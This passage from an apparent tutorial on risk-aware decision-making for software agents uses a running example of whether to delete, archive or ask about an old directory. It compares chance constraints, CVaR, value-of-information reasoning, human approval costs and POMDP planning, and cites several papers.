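The more basic weakness is that a cap depends only on a harm's probability, not its severity. Suppose there is a 0.9% chance that someone needs a directory, and deleting it carries a 0.09% risk of permanent loss, which is within the limit. If the directory holds a company's only payroll records and losing them would reduce utility by 100,000 points, deletion has an expected utility of about −80. An agent that still counts the loss in its utility would refuse, but one whose designer removed the loss from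 the utility, on the theory that the cap deals with safety, would delete the directory.

### Absolute priority for safety

Even if safety matters most, the cap can't be zero, because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk of permanent loss and would be ruled out. The table of scores shows no such risk for archiving and asking, but that is a simplification. Copying files to an archive occasionally corrupts one, and a message to the owner may reach the wrong person, who answers "yes, delete it". Doing nothing is also risky because a full disk can stop a database from saving its records.

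Under a less crude version, the agent minimises the probability of harm and considers efficiency only when two actions are equally safe. Exact ties almost never happen, so the agent would spend an afternoon reducing a risk from two in a billion to one in a billion, then look for another check to run. Exempting risks below some tiny level is sensible, but it turns the rule into a chance constraint with a very small Δ.

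Even a cap above zero can be so strict that it leaves the agent with no permitted action. Moss and colleagues' algorithm handles this by starting from the designer's target and adjusting the cap as it searches. In a simpler system, the designer could name a fallback, such as taking the least risky action available or asking a human for help. The fallback needs as much thought as the cap because the agent will use it when every action exceeds the cap.

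### When to apply the cap

Whether a plan meets a cap can depend on when the agent calculates the risk. Suppose that before opening the log, the agent plans to delete if there are no reads and to ask otherwise. Of 10,000 directories, 100 are needed but show no reads, and the backup fails for 10 of those. The plan's risk of permanent loss is 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%, which meets the cap. If the agent then opens the log and finds no reads, the directory is one of 8,650 with no reads, 10 of which would be permanently lost if deleted. The risk of deleting is now 0.116%, which breaks the cap.

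The plan passed because the agent would ask about 1,350 of the directories, and asking carried no risk, which lowered the average across all of them. In *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023) criticize chance constraints in general for averaging over the futures that different observations would lead to. They acknowledge that an earlier algorithm partly fixes this by applying the cap again at each later stage.

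Their own constraint has two levels. The agent checks whether its beliefs in each possible future would pass a safety test, and the futures that pass must together have at least a stated probability. If the test is a risk of at most 0.1% and the stated probability is 90%, the plan for the directory fails, because the log contains no reads in 86.5% of cases and none of those cases passes the test. Safe branches can no longer mask a dangerous one, but the designer has to choose two numbers instead of one.

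### Judging an action by its worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes severity into account. It is an action's average outcome in a set worst fraction of cases, such as the worst 1%. The agent chooses the action with the best average.

The method comes from finance, where an older measure, value at risk (VaR), gives the loss that a portfolio will not exceed with a stated probability, such as 99%. Sarykalin and colleagues explain that a limit on VaR is equivalent to a chance constraint, and that neither accounts for the size of losses beyond the cutoff. For example, traders who sell certain options collect a small fee nearly every time but very rarely suffer an enormous loss. If that loss is rarer than the cutoff, its size doesn't affect VaR, but a larger loss makes CVaR worse. In one of their case studies, the portfolio with the best VaR had a maximum loss about 20% larger than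 the portfolio with the best CVaR.

After a log with no reads, deletion leads to permanent loss in 0.116% of cases, to a restored backup in 1.04% and to a clean result in the rest. The worst 1% consists of all the permanent losses and enough of the restored backups to make up the remaining 0.884%. Its average is

(0.116 × (−990) + 0.884 × (−40)) ÷ 1 ≈ −150.

For archiving, the worst 1% are all cases where someone needs the directory, which score −18. For asking they score −4. The agent asks.

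The calculation had to count some of the restored backups and leave out others. This never happens with smoothly varying losses, which Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) assumed in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*. Their later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, covers losses that come in lumps.

Their main contribution was a formula that finds CVaR without sorting anything. If losses count as positive and t is the worst fraction, then

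CVaR = the minimum, over all cutoffs c, of c + (1 ÷ t) × E[the amount by which the loss exceeds c, or 0].

For deletion the best cutoff is 40, because any other gives a larger number. Only a permanent loss exceeds 40, by 950 points and with probability 0.116%, so the formula gives 40 + 0.00116 × 950 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 150, as before. The formula is unnecessary for three actions, but it matters a great deal when choosing among millions of possible portfolios or routes. If losses depend linearly on the choice and the agent works from sampled scenarios, finding the option with the smallest CVaR becomes a linear programme, which computers solve quickly even when it is large.

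Suppose an agent looks only at the worst 1% of cases and someone needs 0.5% of directories. In a batch of 10,000, that is 50 directories. The worst 1% contains 100 cases, so half of them involve a directory that someone needs, and the agent in effect treats a probability of 0.5% as 50%. Up to p = 1%, judging by the worst 1% is the same as maximising expected utility with p multiplied by 100, so all the thresholds are 100 times lower. The agent deletes only if p is below 0.025%, archives up to about 0.067% (one directory in 1,500), and asks the owner about everything else.

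Few owners would tolerate that for long. Some would start approving every request without reading it, so asking them would no longer prevent harm.

A larger fraction makes the agent less cautious. After a log with no reads, a fraction below about 17% leads the agent to ask, one between 17% and 46% leads it to archive, and a higher one leads it to delete. At 100%, the rule is expected utility again. Choosing the fraction is therefore as much a judgement about stakes as choosing the figure of 1,000 was, and the fraction is probably harder to explain to an owner.

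CVaR also depends on the numbers the agent knows least about. Sarykalin and colleagues advise against relying on it without a good model of extreme losses. They cite simulations in which estimates of VaR were more stable than estimates of CVaR when extreme losses were relatively common. However, they consider the comparison flawed because the two measures describe different parts of the distribution at the same percentage. If the backup fails 20% of the time instead of 10%, the CVaR of deletion falls from about −150 to about −260. This doesn't change the agent's choice, because deletion would score −40 in its worst 1% even with a perfect backup, and asking would still win.

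Sarykalin and colleagues note that a trader may prefer VaR because he doesn't pay for extreme losses himself and can find another job if he is fired. The company's owner, who has to cover those losses, will probably prefer CVaR. Like the trader, a software agent doesn't bear the losses it causes, which is a reason to let the people who would bear them choose the rule.

### Where the rules disagree

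The three rules give the following choices for the directory.

| What the agent knows | Highest expected utility | At most 0.1% risk of permanent loss | Best average over the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (p = 5%) | archive | archive | ask |
| The log shows no reads (p = 1.16%) | delete | archive | ask |
| The log shows reads (p = 29.6%) | ask | ask | ask |

The three rules lead to the same choice when there is clear evidence of danger, but to different ones when harm is unlikely but severe. More computation can't remove this difference, because all three rules start from the same probability in each row.

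One way to see what is at stake is to score every action on two measures and compare them without adding the measures up. An action is Pareto-optimal if no other action is at least as good on both measures and better on one of them. The Pareto front is the set of all such actions. For the log with no reads, the two measures could be expected utility and the average of the worst 1%:

| Action | Expected utility | Average of the worst 1% |
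|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 8.32 | −150 |
| Archive first | 6.71 | −18 |
| Ask the owner | 5.88 | −4 |

Each safer action is also less efficient, so all three are on the front. Waiting an hour for no reason and then asking would not be on the front, so the agent could discard that option without deciding how much efficiency to trade for safety. The front depends on the choice of measures. If safety meant only the probability of permanent loss, asking would no longer be on the front, because archiving also has zero risk and has a higher expected utility.

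The agent can pick a point on the front by setting a minimum for one measure and maximising the other. Rockafellar and Uryasev did this for investors by minimising CVaR among portfolios with at least a given average return. An agent that required an expected utility of at least 6, then chose the option with the best results in the worst 1% of cases, would archive the directory, but if it required at least 7, it would have to delete it.

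The other common method is a weighted sum. mpi-sppy's *Risk Management (CVaR)*, the documentation of an optimisation package, describes an objective that adds average cost and CVaR, each multiplied by a weight. In the directory example, if the two weights add up to 100%, the agent deletes when the average over the worst 1% of outcomes gets less than about 1.2% of the weight, archives when it gets between 1.2% and 5.6%, and asks when it gets more. These thresholds are low because the actions' averages over the worst 1% differ by more than a hundred points, while their expected utilities differ by less than three.

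Weighted sums can miss points on the front. Suppose a slow disk raised the delay penalty for archiving from 3 points to 3.7. Archiving would then have an expected utility of 6.01 and a worst-1% average of −18.7. It would still be on the front, since it has a higher expected utility than asking and a better worst-1% average than deleting, but no weights would give it the highest sum. Deleting has the highest sum if the worst-1% average gets less than about 1.6% of the weight, and asking does if it gets more.

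If each action is a point on a chart with one measure on each axis, maximising a weighted sum is like moving a straight ruler in from the corner where both measures are best until it touches a point. Changing the weights tilts the ruler, but no tilt lets it reach a point that lies in a dent between its neighbours, as the slower archiving option does. An agent that instead maximised expected utility while requiring a worst-1% average of at least −20 would find that option. The two methods reach the same points when the options form a continuous range and the front bulges outwards everywhere, as in many portfolio problems, but this isn't guaranteed for an agent with a short list of separate actions.

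### Small risks over many actions

So far the agent has faced one directory, but a cleanup job may involve hundreds. If an action fails with probability p and the actions after it fail with probability p′, the chance that something goes wrong is p + (1 − p)p′, provided the failures are independent. Moss and colleagues use this formula to carry risk through a plan. Two deletions with a risk of 0.1% each have a combined risk of 0.1999%. For 200 deletions, the chance of at least one permanent loss is

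1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18%.

Each of those deletions meets a cap of 0.1%, but together they carry a nearly one in five chance of at least one disaster. For 1,000 deletions, the chance is 63%. A designer who capped the risk of single actions because a 0.1% chance of disaster seemed tolerable has accepted a much larger risk overall, perhaps without noticing.

Keeping the total risk of 200 deletions under 0.1% would require a limit of about 0.0005% on each. With a backup that fails one time in ten, the agent could then delete a directory only if the probability that someone needs it was below one in 20,000, so it would archive or ask about nearly everything. Alternatively, the agent can have one risk budget for the whole job and use it where it gains most, for instance on large directories with old logs. Several language-model agents can also share a risk budget.

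Expected utility doesn't have this problem as long as losses simply add up. At p = 1%, where deletion just meets the cap, deleting is worth 8.55 points and archiving 6.75. Over 200 directories, the totals are 1,710 for deleting and 1,350 for archiving, and the total for deleting already includes the average penalty for permanent losses. Under the designer's own penalties and rewards, an 18% chance of losing something is therefore worth accepting. A designer who is alarmed by that conclusion has probably set the penalty for a loss too low, or has forgotten that losing five directories at once may be more than five times as bad as losing one.

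The 18% figure also depends on each directory having its own backup. If a single backup covers all 200 and fails one time in ten, the chance of any permanent loss is about 8.7%. The average number of lost directories is 0.2 either way, but when there is a loss, the agent destroys an average of 2.3 directories with a shared backup and 1.1 with separate ones. The shared backup is therefore better under a cap on the probability of any loss, while separate backups are better for an owner who could survive losing one directory but not several.

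## When to check, ask or wait before acting

An agent can often learn more before it acts by opening a log, testing a backup, asking a person or waiting. Each of these takes time or other resources, and the value of information is the most the agent should give up to get that information. Ronald Howard set out how to calculate this value in a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*. An agent can use the same calculation to decide whether to compute for longer or which tool to consult.

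### What a check is worth

For evidence e, which may turn out in several ways, the value of information is

VOI = Σ P(e) × [highest EU(a given e)] − [highest EU(a) now].

The sum is the expected utility of the best action once the agent has seen the evidence, averaged over what the evidence may show. The last term is the expected utility of the best action without the evidence.

Without the access log, the agent does best to archive the directory, which scores 5.75 points. With the log, it deletes the directory if there are no reads and asks the owner if there are any, which averages 7.61 points. The log is worth 7.61 − 5.75 = 1.86 points. Opening the log takes almost nothing off the score, so the agent should read it. If an administrator had to recover the log from an old tape, and that took 3 points off the score, the agent should archive the directory without it.

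An agent that knew for certain whether anyone needed the directory would delete it in 95% of cases and leave it alone in the rest, for an expected score of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5. So perfect knowledge would raise the expected score by 9.5 − 5.75 = 3.75 points, and no check can raise it by more. Asking the owner gives perfect knowledge but takes 4 points off the score, so it isn't worthwhile at the outset.

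Reading the log changes how much the answer to the same question is worth to the agent. The agent can also leave the directory alone without asking, which scores 0.

| What the agent knows | Best score without asking | Average score if it knew the truth | Value of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (p = 5%) | 5.75 (archive) | 9.50 | 3.75 |
| No reads (p = 1.16%) | 8.32 (delete) | 9.88 | 1.56 |
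| Reads (p = 29.6%) | 0 (leave alone) | 7.04 | 7.04 |

Learning the truth is worth more than its 4-point penalty only in the last row. A check with a small penalty can therefore show when one with a larger penalty is worthwhile.

Many systems instead ask whenever their uncertainty is high enough, but uncertainty alone doesn't determine how much an answer is worth. An agent that puts the probability that the directory is needed at 5% is as uncertain as one that puts it at 95%. Learning the truth is worth 3.75 points to the first but only 0.5 to the second, which can leave the directory alone and will seldom be wrong. The value peaks at 7.2 points when the probability is 28%, where archiving the directory and leaving it alone are equally good. At 50%, where uncertainty is greatest, the value is 5 points.

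### Information that cannot change the choice

Testing the backup before deciding would be worth about 1.58 points at the outset, because the agent would delete if the backup worked and archive if it didn't. Once a log has shown reads, the test would be worth nothing, because the agent would ask the owner whatever the result, and once it has a true answer, it never deletes a directory that someone needs.

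Free information can't lower the expected utility of an agent that updates by Bayes' rule and then picks the best action, because the agent could always ignore what it learned. Archiving has an expected utility of 6.71 if the log shows no reads and −0.41 if it shows reads. Weighted by the probability of each result, these average 5.75, the same as before the check. Checking helps only when the result leads the agent to a better choice. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves that asking a free question can't lower an assistant's expected utility if asking leaves the available actions and their utilities unchanged. That condition fails if the disk fills up while the owner is reading the message.

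A language-model agent may also fail to use what it learns, because it writes a few candidate actions and takes the best of them instead of searching a complete list. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the resulting loss. If scores run from 0 to 1 and each candidate has at least a 50% chance of coming within 0.05 of the best possible action, an agent with one candidate falls short by at most 0.525 on average. With five candidates, the bound is 0.08. An answer that raises the best possible score by 0.1 is therefore certain to help the agent with five candidates, but might not help the agent with one.

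### Checks that pay only together

Most practical methods calculate the value of each check as if the agent would act immediately afterwards, so they can underestimate checks that are useful only in combination.

Suppose another server may hold an encrypted copy of the directory. Deletion is harmless if the copy exists and someone still has the key, and each of these has an independent 40% chance of being true. If the agent confirms only that the copy exists, deletion scores 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2.75 = 5.65, which is still below 5.75 for archiving. Confirming only the key gives the same result, so either check alone is worth nothing because the agent would archive whatever it found. Making both checks raises the expected score by 0.16 × (10 − 5.75) = 0.68 points, since in 16% of cases the agent learns that it can delete safely. If each check lowered the score by 0.2 points, an agent looking one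 step ahead would make neither, while an agent that considered the two together would expect a net gain from making both.

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a task of planning shared rides for two vehicles. For each missing fact, it measures how much worse the safest plan could be than the best plan if the planner didn't know that fact. For a rule limiting each ride to 25 minutes, the figure was 0 when the planner knew only the company's records, but 14.1% once it knew every other missing fact. For an early return time for one vehicle, the figure fell from 35.3% to 0.7%. A planner that ranked its questions only once, at the start, would never ask about the ride limit.

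Looking further ahead solves the problem in principle, but the number of possible sequences of checks and answers grows very quickly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues describe their one-step method as myopic and leave a multi-step version to future work.

### Waiting as a check

An agent can also learn by waiting, if something may happen in the meantime. Suppose the server kept no access log, so the agent could only start one and come back the next day. If a day's log were as informative as the old one, it would be worth the same 1.86 points, and waiting would be worthwhile only if the penalty for a day's delay were smaller. The delay for archiving alone carries a penalty of 3 points, so the penalty for a whole day would probably be too large.

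An agent has less reason to wait when mistakes are easy to undo. With a backup that always worked, the agent would delete at the start for 7.5 points, and the log would be worth 1.06 instead of 1.86. Archiving has a similar effect because it frees the space immediately and leaves the final decision open. The agent gives up a few points so that the job isn't held up while it finds out more.

### When a cap makes ignorance pay

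Under a chance constraint that applies again after every observation, free information can have a negative value. Suppose a different server has 10,000 old directories, and someone needs 90 of them (0.9%). Former employees own 6,000 of the directories, and someone needs 30 of these (0.5%). Current staff own the other 4,000, and someone needs 60 of these (1.5%). The cap on permanent loss is still 0.1%, and the backup fails one time in ten.

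If the agent doesn't check the staff list, deletion carries a risk of 0.09%, which the cap allows, and scores 8.70. If it checks, it can still delete the directories of former staff, which scores 9.28. For current staff, the risk of deletion is 0.15%, which exceeds the cap, so the agent has to archive, which scores 6.63. The average score with checking is 8.22, or 0.48 points lower than without it. If there were no cap, the agent would delete in both cases, and checking would not change the average score.

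Checking reduces the risk of permanent loss from 0.09% to 0.03%. The agent is under-rewarded for this reduction because the designer's penalty for permanent loss, 1,000 points, is lower than the one the cap implies. With a penalty of 2,800 points, the same check would be worth 0.60. Under the original numbers, an agent that plans ahead would avoid the staff list, which is undesirable in a system meant to be careful.

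Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an early example in which partial and perfect information both had negative value, and perfect information was worse. To see how this can happen, suppose a rule requires a town to keep its risk of flooding each spring at or below 1%, and barriers costing $10,000 hold in 99 springs out of 100. With a perfect forecast, the town would know when those barriers would fail. In that spring, the rule would force it to build stronger ones for, say, $2 million, even if the flood would do only $100,000 of damage. The forecast would raise the average cost from $10,000 to as much as $29,900 a year.

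Climate economists face the same problem when they cap the probability of exceeding a temperature target. Neubersch, Held and Otto (2014), in *Operationalizing climate targets under learning*, note that learning more about the climate can then have negative expected value or leave no policy that meets the target. They propose weighing the cost of cutting emissions against the risk of overshooting, instead of capping that risk.

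Blau's example started a long argument. Charnes and Cooper (1975) replied in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis* that he had hinted at wider objections to chance constraints without developing them. A later paper by Jagannathan added a utility function to the problem, and information then no longer had negative value. *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”* argued that this changes the problem and so doesn't refute Blau. Nau (1987), in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to show how hard it is to explain the value of information under a chance constraint. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* was the harshest, calling the method "seriously deficient as a modeling technique".

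That goes too far for an agent whose owner can say how much risk is tolerable but not how to weigh risk against benefit. The designer can keep the cap and make important checks compulsory, so the agent can't gain by skipping them. Applying the cap once, to the whole plan, also removes the reason to skip checks, since the agent could look at the staff list and still delete. But the low risk of safe branches can then offset the high risk of a dangerous one.

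### Weighing questions against the user's effort

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to language-model agents that can ask their users questions. The model gives a probability for each thing the user might want, writes some yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, and predicts how the user would answer each question under each possibility. If the value of the best question exceeds a fixed penalty for asking, the model asks it. Otherwise, it acts.

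The experiments used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in four domains. In the first, the agent guessed an animal from a list of 100, for a reward of 1. In the second, it picked a diagnosis from 15 diseases, for a reward of 10. In the other two, it chose a flight for a user whose past choices were known and shopped from a vague request. The alternative strategies were never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when to ask, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold.

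Two dialogues show how the stakes affect when an agent stops asking questions. In the animal game, the agent using the value of information had the right answer after eight questions and stopped, although it was only 55% confident. With a 90% confidence threshold, it would have kept asking until the seventeenth question. In the medical case, the agent reached 90% confidence in the wrong diagnosis after nine questions. The next question was still worth 0.70 points, more than the 0.05-point penalty for asking it, so the agent continued and changed its diagnosis.

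The averages are less one-sided. The table below gives Gemini's combined results on the two guessing games. The score covers ten animal games and one diagnosis, so the maximum before deductions is 20.

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best alternative, tuned for that cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

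When the penalty per question was high, the agent asked too many questions and did worse than an agent that never asked. With exact calculations, it would never do worse on average, since it could always choose to ask nothing. The error must come from the model's estimates of its own uncertainty or of what the answers would tell it. With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 per question, asking up to 20 questions scored 14.40, while using the value of information to decide whether to ask scored 14.14.

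Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, but their tables show it behind in at least four, two of them by small margins. The size of its lead is also uncertain. For the same model and games at a cost of 0.05, one table gives a lead of 1.36 points and another gives 0.26. The method's clearer advantage is that it needs no tuning, whereas the best confidence threshold changed with the task and the cost.

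### Acting first and being corrected

If a mistake is easy to reverse, an agent can learn from the user's correction instead of asking beforehand. Suppose an agent is 70% sure what a user means, and a correct result is worth 1 point. Asking first deducts 0.1 points, so it scores 0.9. If a correction deducts 0.2 points, acting first scores 1 in 70% of cases and 0.8 in the rest. The average is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94, so the agent should act. If a wrong first attempt also destroyed something worth 5 points, the average would fall to −0.56 and the agent should ask.

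Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built this comparison into an assistant called REVOIR. It keeps five guesses about what the user wants, weights them by how well they fit the conversation, and simulates the user's answers and corrections. They tested it on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions like those people type into a search engine. A separate language model, GPT-4o mini, played the user and scored the final answers from 0 to 1.

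With the small model Llama 3.1 8B and no corrections allowed, REVOIR's best score was about 0.55, after 5.6 questions. A version that chose the questions that would most reduce its uncertainty asked up to nine and stayed below 0.54. The range for comparison is narrow, from 0.49 for answering without any questions to 0.62 for a model that had seen the correct answer. Another method, which sampled 20 responses and took a majority vote on whether to ask, reached 0.56 but used far more computation.

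When the simulated user could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR scored 0.57 with 3.6 questions and corrections in total. The uncertainty-reducing version scored 0.58 but needed 6.9. Every other method also took more of the user's time than REVOIR when corrections were possible. Even at its higher reasoning settings, GPT-5.4 mini asked very few questions and gave less accurate answers than REVOIR.

The gains were larger in ADAPT, a simulated kitchen where an agent prepares meals for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Using the larger Llama 3.1 70B and examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. An agent trained to ask questions satisfied about 44%, while asking about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also satisfied about six percentage points more than an agent that always asked, so asking more questions isn't enough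 to find out what someone wants.

All of these users were simulated, and simulated users can be unrealistically helpful. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play someone who needs a plan, over 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or hinted at a problem without giving the fact that would correct it. An ordinary language model in the same role left out the fact in only 7% of replies. In the example above, if 43% of corrections lacked the fact the agent needed and it then failed, acting first would be worth 0.7 + 0.3 × (0.57 − 0.2) = 0.81, and asking first would be better.

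### Finding the facts that matter

Tang and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether agents ask about the right things. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, contains 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and scheduling nurses. The agent receives an incomplete description, and a simulated person, modelled on the human sessions, knows the missing facts. Because a solver can find the best plan with and without each fact, the researchers could calculate which facts matter. They paired many of the facts that matter with a "twin", which sounds equally important but leaves the best plan unchanged. For instance, if one vehicle's early return matters, the twin might be an early return for the other vehicle.

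| Model | First plan impossible to carry out | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 81% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 98% | 3% | 0% |

When the same models received every fact at the start, only 5% to 28% of their plans were impossible to carry out, so most of the failures came from missing information rather than poor planning. The models that asked regularly learned a slightly larger share of the relevant facts than of the twins, but the margins of error overlap, and each model attempted each task only once. The difference disappeared on 17 of the larger tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions in each of these and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins.

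The test is stricter than ordinary conversation in that the simulated person answers only questions about specific objects. "Is there anything else I should know?" gets no useful reply, though a helpful colleague might respond with the fact the agent needs.

Giving agents two chances to revise a rejected plan helped considerably, especially on smaller tasks. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, yet the share of its plans that were impossible to carry out fell from 98% to 58% after revision. An agent that deletes files may not get a second attempt, so the first plan is the better measure for such actions.

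### What human approval costs and catches

Dong and colleagues assign the same penalty to every question and acknowledge that this is a simplification. A tenth interruption in an hour probably disrupts a person more than the first, and a question during an emergency disrupts them even more.

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) reports that, for a bank's AI customer-service agent, human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of the costs that vary with use, while running the language model makes up only 20% to 25%. If oversight costs rise in proportion to the number of reviews, halving the reviews would save about three times as much as halving the cost of the model. The figures come from the consultancy's own experience, with no published method, and don't cover how many mistakes oversight catches.

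A reviewer who never changes the agent's action adds no value in Howard's sense. Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB argues in The Business Times article *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that banks should collect evidence of where reviews catch serious problems and where they only add delay. He adds that a bank may still need a review for accountability even if it rarely changes anything.

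The running example assumes that the owner always gives a true answer, but a real owner may approve a request out of habit without reading it. Anthropic found that experienced users let Claude Code run without manual approval more often, but that finding doesn't show how carefully they read the requests they still approve manually. Dong, Nguyen-Hien, Tang and their colleagues didn't measure this either.

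Its effect on the agent's choice is easy to calculate. Let h be the share of requests that the owner approves unread. If someone needs the directory, an unread approval leads to deletion and costs an extra 135 points on average, so the expected utility of asking falls from 6 − 10p to

6 − 10p − 135hp.

If the log shows reads, that comes to 3.04 − 40h, where h is the share of requests the owner approves without reading them. If h is above about 7.6%, the agent would do better to leave the directory alone than to ask and delete it on approval.

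How often the agent asks may affect h. An agent that reads the log first asks about 13.5% of directories, and the owner should refuse about three in ten of those requests. If the agent instead asks about every directory, the owner gets 19 harmless requests for each harmful one. An owner who approved them all would be right 95% of the time, so the owner seems much more likely to start approving out of habit.

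A designer could estimate h by occasionally sending a request to delete a directory that someone certainly needs, with the deletion disabled. With 200 such tests, the typical error would be about two percentage points, although the tests would take up the owner's attention. The agent can also make a careless approval less harmful by archiving the directory after a "yes" instead of deleting it. Asking would then still be better than leaving the directory alone, as long as the owner approved fewer than about 17% of requests unread.

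## Tracking risk while the situation changes

An agent that checks a directory's access log at noon and finds no reads has good reason to delete the directory immediately. If it works on other jobs for two hours first, that evidence goes out of date, so the agent has to adjust its probabilities for the passage of time as well as for new evidence. It also has to plan ahead, because an action can change what it sees and can do later.

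### Predict, then correct

A dynamic Bayesian network contains a copy of each changing variable for every time step. Arrows from one step to the next show how the situation changes, either by itself or because the agent acted. In the directory example, an arrow runs from whether anyone needs the directory at noon to whether anyone needs it at one o'clock. The table for the later variable has one row for the case where someone needed the directory at noon and one for the case where nobody did.

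Filtering means working out how probable each present situation is, given everything the agent has observed so far. It repeats two steps. The agent first predicts, by moving its probabilities forward through the tables that link the time steps. It then corrects the prediction with Bayes' rule when new evidence comes in. The result is its belief state, a probability distribution over the situations it may be in. As a formula,

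b′(s′) ∝ P(o given a and s′) × Σ P(s′ given s and a) × b(s).

Here b(s) is the probability of situation s before the step, a is the agent's action, o is the new observation, and the sum covers every earlier situation s. The sign ∝ means the agent rescales the results to add up to 1. The sum is the prediction, and the factor in front of it is the correction. If the arrows reach back only one time step, the agent can discard old evidence after each update, because the belief state already contains everything the evidence implies about the present.

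Suppose an unneeded directory has a 1% chance of becoming needed each hour because a scheduled job starts keeping files there. (If the directory were gone, the job would make a new one.) If the log contains no reads, the probability that the directory is needed is 1.16%. An hour later it is 1.16% + 1% × 98.84% = 2.14%. Repeating the calculation gives the later rows of the table.

| Time since the agent read the log | Probability of need | Delete now | Archive first | Ask the owner |
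|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.16% | 8.32 | 6.71 | 5.88 |
| 1 hour | 2.14% | 6.89 | 6.46 | 5.79 |
| 2 hours | 3.12% | 5.47 | 6.22 | 5.69 |
| 6 hours | 6.94% | −0.06 | 5.26 | 5.31 |

After about 82 minutes, the probability passes 2.5% and the best action changes from deleting to archiving, even though the agent has received no new evidence. As soon as it reads the log, the agent can calculate when deleting will stop being the best action.

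Now suppose the agent checks the log again every hour. In any hour, a needed directory has a 20% chance of showing reads and an unneeded one has a 1% chance. After the first hour, new reads would raise the probability of need from 2.14% to about 30%, while their absence would lower it to 1.74%. If the log continues to show no reads, the probability still rises slowly, to above 2.5% after the third check, and eventually levels off at about 4.3%. This is because an hour without reads is only weak evidence that the directory is unneeded, and the directory may become needed at any time.

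The 1% rate should be checked as carefully as the prior. If needed directories never fell out of use again, someone would need 64% of these directories after 100 hours, which makes no sense on a server where the usual share is 5%. For that share to stay constant, about 19% of needed directories would have to fall out of use each hour. The probability would then rise from 1.16% to 1.9% after one hour and 2.5% after two, and level off at the 5% prior as the evidence from the old log faded. The agent would still switch to archiving after about two hours, but the probability would never get high enough for it to ask the owner.

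### Planning without seeing the true state

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, adds actions and rewards to this model. It specifies the possible states, actions and observations, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, the probability of each observation, and the reward for each action in each state. A discount factor makes later rewards count less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Since the agent can't see the state, it chooses actions based on its belief state to try to maximise the expected total of its discounted rewards.

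Planning this way can change whether the agent should wait. Suppose it has found no reads and could wait an hour without a delay penalty, then check the log once more. It would delete the directory in the 98.6% of cases with no new reads and ask the owner in the rest, for an average of 7.41 points. Deleting immediately scores 8.32. The extra hour of log data adds 0.52 points, but the growing chance that someone needs the directory subtracts 1.43.

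Exact solutions are feasible only for small POMDPs. Even with two states, the probability of need can be any number between 0 and 1, and a complete policy must specify an action for each one. Online planners avoid this by choosing an action only for the agent's current belief state. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) builds on POMCP, a widely used online planner.

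1. The agent stores its belief state as a set of particles, each of which is one possible true state. It picks a particle at random, so likely states come up more often.
2. It simulates a course of action from that state. At points it has explored before, it picks the action with the highest V + c√(log N ÷ n), where V is the action's average score so far, N is the number of visits to that point, n is the number of times it has tried the action there, and c sets how much it explores. The second term favours actions it has rarely tried. Beyond the explored part, it can pick actions at random.
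3. A simulator supplies the next state, observation and reward at each step, down to a set depth.
4. The agent backs up the result by updating the average score of every action along the path.
5. After enough simulations, or when time runs out, it takes the action with the best average score. It then observes what really happens, moves to the matching branch of the tree and starts again.

The particles stored at that branch become the new belief state, so the agent never has to calculate the filtering formula exactly. This makes very large problems manageable, but the planner may miss rare disasters. For the directory with no reads, deletion causes permanent loss in 0.116% of cases. If the agent simulates 100 deletions, there is an 89% chance that none ends in permanent loss, and the agent then overrates deletion, scoring it about 9.5 on average instead of 8.32. If exactly one does, the average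 drops to about −0.5 and the agent becomes too cautious.

If all 40,000 simulations that Sheng and colleagues run at each step tried deletion, about 46 would end in permanent loss, and the average would be much more reliable. A designer can also calculate the average loss from a failed backup in advance, as in the decision network, so that the search doesn't have to sample that loss by chance. Neither remedy limits the risk the agent may take, but researchers have developed separate methods that do.

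### Estimating failure during the search

ConstrainedZero, the planner by Moss and colleagues that maximises reward under a chance constraint, uses a neural network to estimate risk. Given the mean and standard deviation of the belief state, the network estimates the expected reward, which actions look promising, and the probability that the agent will fail from that point on. To train it, the researchers run many simulated episodes and label each belief state by whether a failure followed. They then retrain the network and use it to run new episodes.

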